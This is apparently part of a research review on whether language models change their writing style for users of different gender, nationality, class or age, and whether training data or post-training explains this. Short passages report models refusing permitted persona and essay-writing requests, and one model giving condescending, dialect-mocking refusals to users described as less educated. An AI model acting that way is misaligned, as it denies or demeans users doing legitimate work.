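With a split of 52.1% to 47.9%, the woman's name gets the simpler answer about 42 more times than the man's in 1,000 pairs. If simplicity is normally distributed, this corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.07. Someone guessing from the simplicity of one answer whether the user had a woman's or a man's name would be right about 51.5% of the time. Because both answers in a pair are to the same prompt, a *d* this small also means that repeating the prompt under the same name would usually change the answer's simplicity far more than changing the name would.

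If ChatGPT answered 100 million requests twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's, the woman's answer would be the simpler one about 4.2 million more times than the man's. This need not do any harm, and Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference between genders in the rated accuracy or clarity of the answers. But the score of 52.1% is an average, so it could come from a tiny shift in every answer, or from an obvious shift in about 4% of answers and none in the rest. An obvious shift would matter much more to the users who received those answers.

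The scores also depend on GPT-4o's ratings. For simple language, these correlated only 0.48 with people's ratings and favoured the same answer as people did 58% of the time. Given two corrections of the sentence "I are to finish this", GPT-4o rated one as certainly using simpler language, while people slightly preferred the other. Eloundou and colleagues expect human ratings to be even closer to 50%, and treat these results as a demonstration of the method.

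A first name is a weak cue. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test of implicit bias, points out that *Jean* is a woman's name in English and a man's in French. The 30 American names avoid this problem because at least 98% of the people given each name were of the same gender. But swapping names cannot detect any effect of how women and men phrase their requests, because the wording of the request stays the same.

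### Softened and direct requests

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested phrasing with 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of these, 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two ways. The softened version had more of the features that Lakoff and later researchers linked to women, such as hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and "we". The direct version had fewer of these and more determiners, numbers and assertive verbs. For example, one softened request was "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team", and its direct version was "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team".

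GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model answered both versions. The main analysis used paired tests, which compare the replies to the two versions of each request. Replies to softened requests were generally easier to read and used shorter words. GPT-4's replies to these requests were also less formal, as measured by the F score, which is based on counts of word classes.

| Document | Softened request | Direct request | p-value |
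|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 60.2 | 63.1 | < 0.001 |
| Job application | 66.0 | 67.7 | 0.002 |
| Resignation letter | 59.7 | 61.0 | 0.24 |

The main text gives a p-value of 0.033 for resignation letters. The table's value differs, probably because it comes from a test that ignores the pairing. With only 27 letters, the evidence is weak either way.

The gaps are modest. The softened and direct requests for emails differed in formality by 15 points, and about a fifth of that difference appeared in the replies. Softened requests contained 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers as direct ones, but the replies did not differ significantly in their rate of politeness markers or in a measure of how confident they sounded.

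Some results don't fit the pattern. GPT-4's emails had a higher type-token ratio after softened requests, which Van Koevering and Field count as a sign of more sophisticated language. But these emails were also shorter, which automatically raises the ratio, so this is weak evidence against the pattern. Mistral fits the pattern less well. Two measures of its emails were significantly higher after softened requests, but only readability was expected to rise, so at least one of these increases contradicts the pattern. The models' resignation letters showed few differences of any kind.

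### Whether gender explains the effect

Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use phrasing as a proxy for gender and respond with a stereotype. A simpler explanation is that "let's compose an email together" invites a conversational reply. GPT-4's reply to that request began "I'd be happy to help you compose an email" and proposed starting with a basic structure, while its reply to the direct request began with the subject line.

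The formality score covers the whole reply, including any opening addressed to the user. In the example, the opening is about 30 words and would have an F score of roughly 47. Adding it to an email that scores 63, for a total of 200 words, lowers the score by about 2.4 points. If GPT-4 opened this way after every softened request and never after a direct one, the openings alone would explain most of the 2.9-point gap in emails. The email itself, which a colleague would read, could be equally formal in both cases. Scoring only the finished document would show whether its formality differs.

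The softened versions of the requests may also exaggerate how women write. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewrites kept the original task, but on a five-point scale of realism they gave the softened versions 3.35, the direct versions 4.33 and real requests 4.37. About half of the rewritten email requests contained a tag question, compared with under 1% of the real WildChat text that the researchers checked.

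Some softened requests may have stated a gender. GPT-4 had instructions to use more pronouns, including "she" and "her", and one rewritten request for a sailing instructor's cover letter includes the phrase "bringing out her passion for the water", although the original did not mention the instructor's gender. In such cases, the experiment changes both the phrasing and an explicit gender cue.

Van Koevering and Field tested whether the models were merely mirroring the style of the request. In emails, the formality of the request explained only 8% of the variation in the formality of the reply, according to their table, and they conclude that mirroring cannot account for the difference. But most of that variation comes from what each email is about. A difference of half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size explains only about 6% of the total variation, so a predictor that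 explains 8% could account for a gap of that size. A better test would include both the version and the formality of the request in one regression and check whether the version still mattered.

The politeness result is better evidence against simple mirroring, since the models' responses were no more polite despite a very large difference in the requests. But it does not suggest that the models were responding to gender, because a model that stereotyped the user as a woman might be expected to write more politely.

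Researchers could separate the explanations by adding a third version that is equally chatty but has none of the features linked to women. They could also add the features one at a time. Expressive adjectives alone do not invite the model to collaborate, so if they changed the output, the change would be harder to explain without gender.

### Names at the end of a letter

In a second experiment, Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a common woman's or man's name to each request. They report that the names had almost no effect on GPT-4's replies, while the effects of phrasing mostly reappeared. The next table gives the size of both effects, calculated for this report from the published averages. Reading ease is the Flesch score, and word length is in letters.

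| Document | Measure | Softened minus direct | Woman's name minus man's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Reading ease | +1.7 | −1.0 |
| Email | Word length | −0.055 | +0.045 |
| Job application | Reading ease | +3.6 | +0.2 |
| Job application | Word length | −0.14 | −0.03 |

All four effects of phrasing are statistically significant, and none of the effects of names are. The contrast is clear in job applications but less so in emails, where the average effect of a name is more than half as large as that of phrasing and in the opposite direction. The data therefore do not rule out an effect of names in emails. Such an effect would make emails signed by women slightly harder to read, which does not match the stereotype either.

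A sign-off name is also a weak cue, because the model may use it only to fill in the bottom of the letter. An explicit statement about the writer, such as "I am a woman", may have an effect where "Sign off as Mary" has none, but the experiment compares only two implicit cues.

### Looking inside the model

Van Koevering and Field also examined how Llama 3.2 3B processes the two kinds of cue. The model has 28 layers, each of which computes new hidden states from those of the previous layer. For each layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each prompt and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the cue from the averages. The probe did best at the fifth layer, where it identified the phrasing with an accuracy of 0.988 and the gender of the name with an accuracy of 0.717, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

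These figures do not show that the model treats phrasing as a sign of gender. The softened and direct versions differ in many words, so a program that counted "maybe" and "we" might tell them apart nearly as well. A name is only one word in the prompt, and averaging over all the tokens dilutes it. With only 20 names, the probe could also have learned particular names instead of gender, unless the researchers tested it on names that were not used in training.

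The paper's abstract suggests that phrasing and names share a mechanism because both are easiest to detect at the same layer. But the paper also describes the two as largely independent within that layer, which doesn't fit well with a shared mechanism. A more direct test would apply the probe trained on names to prompts without names. If the probe classified softened requests as written by women, the model would plausibly be linking the phrasing with gender.

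Van Koevering and Field next used activation patching, which replaces a model's hidden states at one layer with those from another prompt to see how the output changes. They replaced the hidden states of softened requests with those of the matching direct requests and measured the change in next-token probabilities with Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence was largest in the early layers, at 6.57 for layer 0, and had fallen to 5.44 by layer 22. They conclude that phrasing has its causal effect in the early layers.

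Early layers would probably show the largest effect whatever the two prompts were about, because each layer works from the hidden states of the one before. If researchers replace the hidden states of every prompt token at an early layer, the model goes on to compute almost what it would have computed for the direct request. This in effect swaps the prompts, so the divergence measures how differently the model answers them. Swapping "Write a poem" for "Fix my code" at layer 0 would also have a large effect, but it would not show where the model stores anything about poetry. A useful control would be to patch between two versions that differ as much in wording but have no link to gender, or to replace only the part of the hidden states that the probe uses.

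Finally, they tried to change the model's style by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its hidden states. A moderate push towards the softened style produced hedged text such as "I'm not sure if" and "I think you're probably". A moderate push the other way produced formatting errors and stray place names, and stronger pushes in either direction produced endless repetition. The method changed the amount of hedging but was not a usable way to remove the gap.

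Van Koevering and Field discuss other remedies without testing them. Users could have their requests rephrased automatically, but this would cost extra and place the burden on people who write in the softer style. Developers could train models to fit a document to its audience instead of to the style of the request, as the models already seem to do for politeness. If the conversational explanation is right, users may also be able to solve the problem more simply by asking for only the finished email and stating how formal it should be.

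### Messages in national varieties of English

Real messages avoid the problem of artificial rewriting. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reply to about 50 informal messages by native speakers of each of ten varieties of English. For each variety, they chose ten distinctive features of vocabulary and grammar and counted how many occurred in the messages and in the replies. For six of the varieties, the table shows the number in the replies as a percentage of the number in the messages. The last two columns show how many texts had distinctively British spelling.

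| Variety | Features kept | British spelling, messages | British spelling, replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 72% | 45% | 5% |
| Indian | 16% | 59% | 9% |
| Nigerian | 13% | 22% | 1% |
| Irish | 4% | 58% | 2% |
| Scottish | 3% | 67% | 4% |
| Jamaican | 2% | 13% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 kept 78% of the features of American English. The high figure for British English is weak evidence of adaptation, because nearly all the British features the model kept are also normal in American English. It replied to everyone in something close to its default style, and the words it kept were often repeated from the message. For example, it repeated a Kenyan's "nyawa-choma" (grilled meat) as "nyama choma".

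Native speakers of each variety also rated the replies. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, they rated replies to the other eight varieties on average 15% more condescending, but also 10% more respectful. They rated replies to Indian English the most formal and the least warm, and replies to Jamaican English the least formal. These differences in tone may partly reflect the type of message, because the Indian messages were letters, the Singaporean ones were text messages and the American ones were Reddit posts.

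Raters found GPT-3.5's replies 14% less formal and 9% more stereotyped when the model was told to match the style of the message. GPT-4 was the better imitator, and its imitations were a further 20% less formal and 18% more stereotyped than GPT-3.5's, though also warmer. One Singaporean rater called the "super exaggerated Singlish" of one reply "slightly cringeworthy". Chatbots asked for Nigerian English exaggerated in a similar way by replying in Pidgin.

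In this experiment the model replies to the user, and an American replying to a Jamaican's letter would not adopt Jamaican grammar either. The results suggest that an implicit cue to nationality has little effect on the grammar of the reply unless the prompt asks for imitation, but they do not show how GPT-3.5 would have written a letter on the user's behalf.

### Users described as foreign or less educated

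A statement about the user can affect a model's tone. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions, varying the user's education, country and proficiency in English. They gave the questions to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B and examined the tone of the refusals.

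Claude refused about 11% of questions from foreign users with little education and limited English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Of its refusals to less educated users, 44% contained condescending or mocking language, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. Some of Claude's refusals imitated a dialect, as in "I tink da monkey gonna learn ta interact wit da humans".

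Highly educated users in these experiments included people from Iran and China, so a foreign nationality alone did not produce the mockery, though a stated lack of education apparently did. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they generated are caricatures, which may have prompted the model to respond with caricature. The result applies only to refusals by one model from 2024, and refusals are a small part of what it writes.

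### Posts from richer and poorer communities

The best evidence comparing implicit and explicit cues against a human baseline concerns economic status. For *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 YouTube captions. The lower-status texts came from forums and videos about subjects such as poverty and frugality, and the upper-status texts from forums and videos about hobbies such as golf and sailing. Four models (GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 30B) continued each text from its first 25 words. The researchers compared these continuations with the real ones on 94 features.

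The study used three prompts. The first asked the model only to continue a post, the second also asked for the same style and tone, and the third added that the writer had a lower or upper socioeconomic status. Asking for the same style and tone made little difference. With both of the first two prompts, the models followed some real patterns, such as the higher rate of pronouns, verbs and adverbs in posts by people of lower status.

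Naming the writer's status in the prompt made the models' text differ more between the groups, but often inaccurately. In real posts, upper-status writers used slightly longer words. The models used words of similar length for both groups until the prompt named the status, and then all four exaggerated the difference (a gap ratio above 1). Real upper-status writers also wrote shorter posts, but Mistral and Qwen wrote longer ones for the upper-status group when the prompt named the status (a gap ratio below 0).

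The implicit cue may have had a weak effect because the models saw so little text. Bassignana and colleagues tested this by giving Gemma between 20 and 80 words of each Reddit post, and the overall distance between its text and the real continuations changed little. The groups are less certain, because a golf fan is not necessarily rich. The difference in human writing is also small, with average reading ease scores of 74.0 for lower-status posts and 72.5 for upper-status posts, so a model that is given a class in its prompt and writes to match could easily exaggerate it.

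### Feedback on student essays

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, compared implicit and explicit gender cues by having six models write feedback on 600 school essays. For the implicit cue, the researchers swapped gendered words in the essay, so that "he" became "she" and "Cowboys" became "Cowgirls". For the explicit cue, they left the essay unchanged and described the student to the model, for example as John, at an all-boys school, or Emily, at an all-girls school. They measured the distance between the embeddings of the two sets of feedback and compared it with the distance when the feedback was randomly regrouped.

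| Model | Male words changed to female | Author described as male or female |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | 0 |

The figures in the table are values of Cohen's *d*. Du and colleagues state both that the bias from explicit cues is minor compared with the bias from implicit cues and, elsewhere, that explicit cues have the larger effects. Both statements seem true because the effect of the explicit cue varied between models. It was large in Llama 3 8B, medium in GPT-4o mini, small in GPT-5 mini and absent in the other three, while the implicit cue had a small effect in every model.

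The implicit effect may reflect the topic of the essays rather than the style of the feedback. Feedback on an essay about cowgirls will probably mention cowgirls, which changes the embedding. Changing female words to male ones had no measurable effect in any model, which is puzzling if the models respond to gender itself. One possible explanation is that the two sets of essays covered different subjects, and that swaps like "Cowgirls" changed the topic more than swaps of "she" did.

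To compare wording, the researchers took 50 samples of feedback from each group and focused on the two models with the clearest differences. When the essays given to Llama contained female words, "you" and similar pronouns made up 15.8% of its feedback, compared with 8.5% for the original male words. In one example, Llama referred to "the student" in its feedback on the male version but addressed the student as "you" in its feedback on the female version. GPT-4o mini gave girls more enthusiastic and more directive feedback, and gave boys more suggestions and options.

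These samples came from parts of the data where the groups were already well separated, so they probably overstate the typical difference. Some of the differences are also very small. GPT-4o mini used expressions that support a student's independence 28.0 times per 100 words for boys, 27.1 for girls and 25.5 for students of unstated gender. The last group had the fewest, which suggests that the model was not simply withholding such language from girls. Because the feedback is addressed to the student, these results belong with the evidence that models write more warmly to women, and do not show how a model writes as a woman.

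### Whether explicit or implicit cues have the larger effect

The studies seem to disagree, partly because they use the word "implicit" for very different cues.

| Study | Cues compared | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lutz and colleagues | Group label and surname with title | Label |
| Bassignana and colleagues | Stated status and the text's own style | Stated status |
| Du and colleagues | Description of the author and gendered words in the essay | Description in two models, words in four |
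| Van Koevering and Field | Phrasing and sign-off name | Phrasing |
| Eloundou and colleagues | "I'm a woman" and first names | Names |

The last result is the only one in which a name has a larger effect than a plain statement, and it comes from a side experiment on harmful stereotypes, not style. Eloundou and colleagues compared answers to "I'm a woman. I live in Canada" with answers to "I live in Canada", but compared women's names with men's. If a model's answers when gender is unstated fall between its answers to women and to men, the first comparison captures only part of the difference that the second does. The two experiments with GPT-4o also used different questions. The lower ratings for the statement therefore do not show that it is a weaker cue than a name.

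An explicit statement usually changes a model's style more than a name or a short sample of the user's writing does. The evidence for this is strongest when the prompt also instructs the model to write as a member of the group, as in the experiments with persona labels and economic status. It is weaker when the statement is only background information, which some models appear to ignore. The effect also depends on how the prompt introduces the cue. Harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when ChatGPT received a name through Memory as when it received the same name through Custom Instructions, perhaps because the Custom Instructions came with a note that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

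Phrasing is the main exception, since it changed formality and readability where a sign-off name did not, but it also changed what the user seemed to be asking for. None of these studies compared phrasing with "I am a woman" for the same writing task. Tonneau and colleagues put names and explicit labels into the same kind of memory note. Using this design for cover letters, with softened and direct requests as a third cue, would show whether a model responds to a softened request as it does to a request from a woman, or only as it does to a chatty request.

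## Whether the differences come from stereotypes in training data

A common explanation for the differences is that models learned stereotypes from their training data. This explanation makes three claims that researchers can test separately:

1. The training text contains the association, for example between women and warm wording.
2. The model's output follows the association in direction and size.
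3. Changing the training text changes the output.

The third test is the strictest. Documents that pair "nurse" with "she" also tend to contain women's names, so a model could have learned the difference from either, and only an experiment that edits one of them can show which. A difference that passes all three tests can be traced to the training text, but it isn't necessarily a stereotype, since the text may record how people really write.

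None of the studies below applies these tests to the style of a writer with a stated identity. Most examine the people a text describes, particularly which gender a model gives to a worker in a certain job. They are the closest evidence, but their results may not apply to style.

### Associations in the training text

Most companies keep their training text secret, so much of this research uses OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes both the models' training text and their checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

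*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) applied the first two tests to gender and 220 occupations. The researchers sampled 100,000 documents per occupation from Dolma, OLMo's training text, and counted gendered words such as "she" and "him" in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. The researchers then had OLMo 7B continue openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and recorded which gender the continuation mentioned.

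Each occupation's score was its distance from an even split between women and men. The average was 0.25 in Dolma, equivalent to a split of 75% to 25%, and 0.35 in the model's texts, equivalent to 85% to 15%. The model thus reproduced the direction of the imbalance in the training text and exaggerated its size. Part of the exaggeration may come from the method, because the researchers discarded model texts that mentioned both genders. If 70% of gendered words referred to men and each text contained two such words, chosen independently, 84% of the texts that mentioned only one gender would be about men. Gendered words in a real text usually refer to the same person, so the true effect would be smaller.

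For nationality, *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* (2023) examined BERT, an older model that Google trained on Wikipedia and books. The researchers measured how positive the sentences around each nationality were in that text, then how positively the model treated the same nationality. The correlation was 0.59, so the training text accounted for about a third of the variation between nationalities.

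In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) traced the foods and clothes that OLMo 7B linked to different cultures back to its training data, Dolma. The model completed sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures was eating or wearing, 300 times per culture and topic. The team counted an item as memorised for a culture if an unusually large share of the Dolma documents mentioning the item were also about that culture. By this standard, 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes were memorised. Many of the rest were generic items, such as a T-shirt, that the model gave to more than half of the cultures. Others came from a different culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour. Some cultures that Dolma rarely mentions had no memorised items.

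When a prompt states a nationality, a model may add details that have no basis even in its training text. If the same happens with style, a model trained on few Kenyan cover letters might write a Kenyan applicant's letter in a generic style or one it associates with another country.

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they compared how strongly the training text linked the two words to "Italy", using pointwise mutual information:

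PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [P(*x*, *y*) ÷ (P(*x*) × P(*y*))]

P(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the two words occur together, and P(*x*) and P(*y*) are their separate probabilities. A PMI of zero means the words occur together as often as they would by chance. If they occur together twice that often, the PMI is log 2, or about 0.69.

The researchers then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the sentence that the training text favoured. Neither OLMo 2 1B nor Pythia 1B, another open model, showed this relationship before training, but in both the correlation was consistently positive from step 2,000 onwards. OLMo 2 1B acquired most of its stereotyped preferences in the first 7% of pretraining, while it was learning to produce fluent English. This fits the idea that a model learns stereotypes the same way it learns any other pattern of words.

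### Experiments that change the training text

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues carried out the third test in *Rewriting History* (2025). They took a checkpoint from partway through training and found documents in the next batch of training text that mentioned certain professions. They swapped the gender of the pronouns in these documents, repeated that stretch of training, and compared the result with the original model. They tested whether the model linked a pronoun to a profession more readily when the pairing matched a stereotype. The swap reduced this bias but did not remove it. The associations may also come from names, documents the search missed, or earlier training. *Pythia* (2023) describes an earlier experiment of the same kind, in which swapping pronouns caused no major loss of accuracy.

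Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that had the same design but were trained on different mixtures of text. They used two sets of sentence pairs, on which a score of 50% means the model has no preference for stereotypes. Leaving Reddit out of the training text moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both sets, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Models trained on five mixtures of two large collections scored between 61.0% and 63.5% on one set, with no steady trend as the proportions changed.

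Much of that 2.5-point range could be chance. Scores on the same set had a standard deviation of 0.84 points across ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting point, so five such models would typically span about 2 points. Replacing one broad collection of web text with another therefore seems to make little difference, perhaps because both contain mostly the same stereotypes. Editing the relevant sentences is a more informative test.

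### Before and after post-training

Post-training may instead cause part of the effect by rewarding text that is upbeat, affirms the user's identity or avoids offence. Thaler and colleagues' results show that post-training can change the direction of a bias. The table gives the average distance from an even split, first in Dolma and then in texts written by OLMo 7B at three stages. The second stage came after training on example answers, and the third after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

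| Occupations | Dolma | Before post-training | After examples | After preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 220 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The final model's average score equals Dolma's, but the score ignores which gender is over-represented, and the final model over-represented women in most occupations. The example answers cannot have directly caused this, since 61% of their gendered associations were with men. The preference pairs may have contributed, because the preferred answers were less dominated by men than the rejected ones. However, the original model continued unfinished statements while the later ones answered questions, so the change in prompt could explain part of the change in output.

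*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found a similar shift in the newer OLMo 3 7B. The study used 19,200 short stories about workers in 15 occupations, half with a stated gender and half without. When the prompt gave no gender, training on example answers multiplied the odds that the model would write about a woman by 2.3, enough to turn an even chance into 70%. By the end of post-training, the odds were 3.1 times the original. But the example answers contained only 7.7% more words for women than for men, or about 52% of the gendered words, and mostly associated these occupations with men. Post-training thus made women more common in all the occupations but largely preserved the ranking of occupations by how often the worker was a woman, with carpenters and mechanics still overwhelmingly male.

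Before post-training, stories with a stated gender were slightly more varied when they were about women than when they were about men, by 0.23 standard deviations on a measure based on embeddings. Post-training increased the variety of stories about men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage, and of stories about women by at most 0.27. These figures imply that stories about women were less varied than stories about men at every later stage. This supports the concern that post-training can leave one group portrayed with less variety than another, although the measure mostly reflects content rather than style.

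Stories about both genders became less positive after post-training, possibly because the prompts differed. The post-trained models were told to cover the worker's challenges, while the original model continued a first-person description. The drop is therefore weak evidence against the idea that post-training rewards upbeat text. It was smaller for women, so post-training made stories about women more positive relative to stories about men. This difference did not appear when the model chose the gender itself, so stating the gender seems to have triggered it.

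Other comparisons suggest that post-training removes crude stereotypes from a model's answers without erasing the associations behind them. Eloundou and colleagues measured large reductions in harmful stereotypes in all 19 tasks they selected for this comparison. But their baseline model had already been trained on example answers, so the result covers only the later stages of post-training. They also counted only harmful stereotypes, which would not include a difference such as a slightly warmer letter.

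Yahia and colleagues found that stereotyped preferences between sentences changed little after post-training. For occupations, the preference grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2. Like Van Koevering and Field, they also used activation patching. They disrupted the word for the group in each sentence, then inserted hidden states into the post-trained model to restore the preference. States from the original model worked about as well as the post-trained model's own. The association therefore survived post-training in a form that worked in both models, whether or not it affected what the post-trained model wrote.

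Post-training may also make models worse at using what they have learned about groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) had models judge texts as members of stated groups and compared their judgments with those of real members. Stating a profile improved the match for 10 of 11 models without post-training, but for only 5 of 12 with it. The models were judging text rather than writing it, but the result suggests that a post-trained model can represent a group poorly even if its training text contained the necessary information.

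### What reward models prefer

In many forms of post-training, a reward model scores each answer, and the language model learns to produce answers with higher scores. The reward model is trained on people's choices between answers. If it scores certain kinds of text higher for certain people, training can make the language model write differently for them.

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They trained a reward model based on Llama 2 7B on legal advice from Reddit, using upvotes to identify the better answers. They then gave it two copies of an answer, each opening with a different statement about the writer.

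| Opening of one copy | Opening of the other | First copy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | None | 98.8% |
| "I am a man." | None | 93.0% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90.5% |

The preference was large enough to affect other judgments, which these percentages alone don't show, because a tiny but consistent preference could also produce them. When the worse of two answers began with "I am a woman" and the better one had no added opening, the reward model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from about 79%. Reward models based on six other language models had similar biases, so the researchers suspect that the bias comes from the Reddit data. Adding altered examples to the training data reduced the bias, which is evidence that the third test is met at the post-training stage.

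The experiment did not include a neutral opening such as "I am left-handed" for comparison, so part of the preference could be for any personal statement. It also shows only that this reward model favours a statement of identity, not that it favours a particular style of writing from women.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tests tailoring more directly by keeping an answer the same and changing only the gender or race in the prompt. Answers scored on average about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a man rather than a woman, regardless of which prompt they were written for. This general preference has no effect in GRPO, a common training method that compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

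The researchers also found that an answer received a bonus of about 0.15 points for gender and 0.09 for race when it was scored with the prompt it was written for. If answer A was written for the man's prompt and answer B for the woman's, moving from the woman's prompt to the man's raises A's score by 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.39 and B's by 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09. This shifts the comparison by 0.30 points in favour of A. Unlike the general preference, this shift affects GRPO, which could train a model to write differently for women and men. The size of the effect depends on how widely scores usually vary. The bonus may also reward relevant content as well as tone.

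Reward models can also favour one style whoever the user is. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that they are biased against African American Language, which would push a model towards mainstream English and could explain why models so often return to a default style. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, so training with them does not always correct the stereotypes a model learned earlier.

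The evidence that post-training encourages caution is more anecdotal. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), one model sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping. Such refusals, like the refusals to write essays for certain applicants, more likely come from safety training than from imitating ordinary text.

### Amplification and requests for fairness

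In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) compared the size of a gender gap in texts written by models and by humans. Their benchmark contains 5,400 prompts for biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters, where the stated gender is that of the person described, not the writer. A classifier labels each sentence as agentic or communal, the distinction that Hossain and colleagues used for career plans. A text's agency level is its percentage of agentic sentences minus its percentage of communal ones.

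GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B often produced a larger gap between texts about women and texts about men than human writers did. The human texts were biographies and professor reviews. The researchers found no public collection of reference letters, so for those they used letters that models had written from detailed accounts of a person's career. The gap was smaller in these letters, which may mean that models rely less on stereotypes when they have more facts, but it isn't evidence about letters written by people.

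The researchers also asked the models to avoid bias. The table shows the variance in agency between groups, averaged over the three kinds of text. The last two columns average the results for gender, race and the two combined.

| Model | Gender, ordinary prompt | Gender, fairness prompt | All groups, ordinary prompt | All groups, fairness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.6 | 16.1 | 34.4 | 35.5 |
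| Mistral 7B | 52.0 | 70.5 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.1 | 23.0 | 56.8 | 34.0 |

Wan and Chang conclude that asking for fairness often makes bias worse. But for gender alone, the request roughly halved the variance in two of the three models. Variance grows with the square of a gap, so the increase from 52.0 to 70.5 corresponds to a gap only about 16% wider. Variance also doesn't show the direction of a gap, so a model that overcorrected and described women as more agentic than men would also score high.

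### Knowing a pattern and following it

A model may describe a group accurately when asked but still follow a different pattern when it writes. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States whether men or women more often do each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, the same questions. They also had the models write scripts and other media about a person from one of these countries doing each task, using prompts that didn't mention gender.

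When asked directly, the five general-purpose models gave answers that correlated closely with the local survey (0.81 on average). Those answers implied that men do 44% of the work across the 22 roles, but 66% of the characters the same models wrote were men. The researchers cite a figure of about 75% for film and television.

For cooks, the models' direct answers implied 16% men, but their scripts contained 79%. Picking the likelier gender every time does not fully explain this shift. It could turn an estimate of 60% men into an all-male set of characters, but it would have made almost all the cooks women.

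The shift was strongest in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili, and there was no effect in Hausa. English prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria produced only small, statistically insignificant shifts. Asking for balanced characters made most models overshoot towards women and lowered the correlation between GPT-5.1's characters and the local survey from 0.45 to −0.22.

A model's correct answer about a group is therefore poor evidence of how it will write. For example, a model might correctly state that women and men write cover letters with similar confidence and still make a woman's letter more hesitant. The resemblance to film and television suggests that models imitate the genre they are asked to write, although the researchers did not examine the training text.

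One comparison suggests that training data may have an effect. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, was the only one of the eight to shift towards women. Its developers had trained it further on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with the same underlying design, shifted strongly towards men. The two models also differ in language and other respects, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that edits the training text.

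### Models that guess who wrote a text

Some models treat the register of a text as a sign of the writer's identity. Lee gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked which writer was 17, which 28 and which 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and hedged, and the 45-year-old's was a casual remark about ice hockey tickets. Random guessing would match a third of the answers to the right age on average.

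| Model | Answers matched correctly | 17-year-old's answer assigned to an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 90% |

When the models estimated ages without a list of options, even Claude Fable 5 was right about the 17-year-old only 26% of the time. A reminder that writers adapt to their audience improved one model's accuracy by 21 percentage points, so at least some of its errors came from not considering the audience. But Lee chose texts that contradict expectations. If formal answers usually do come from older writers, a model that had learned the true pattern would also fail this test. The results show that several models use formality as evidence of age, but they don't show that the models overestimate the connection.

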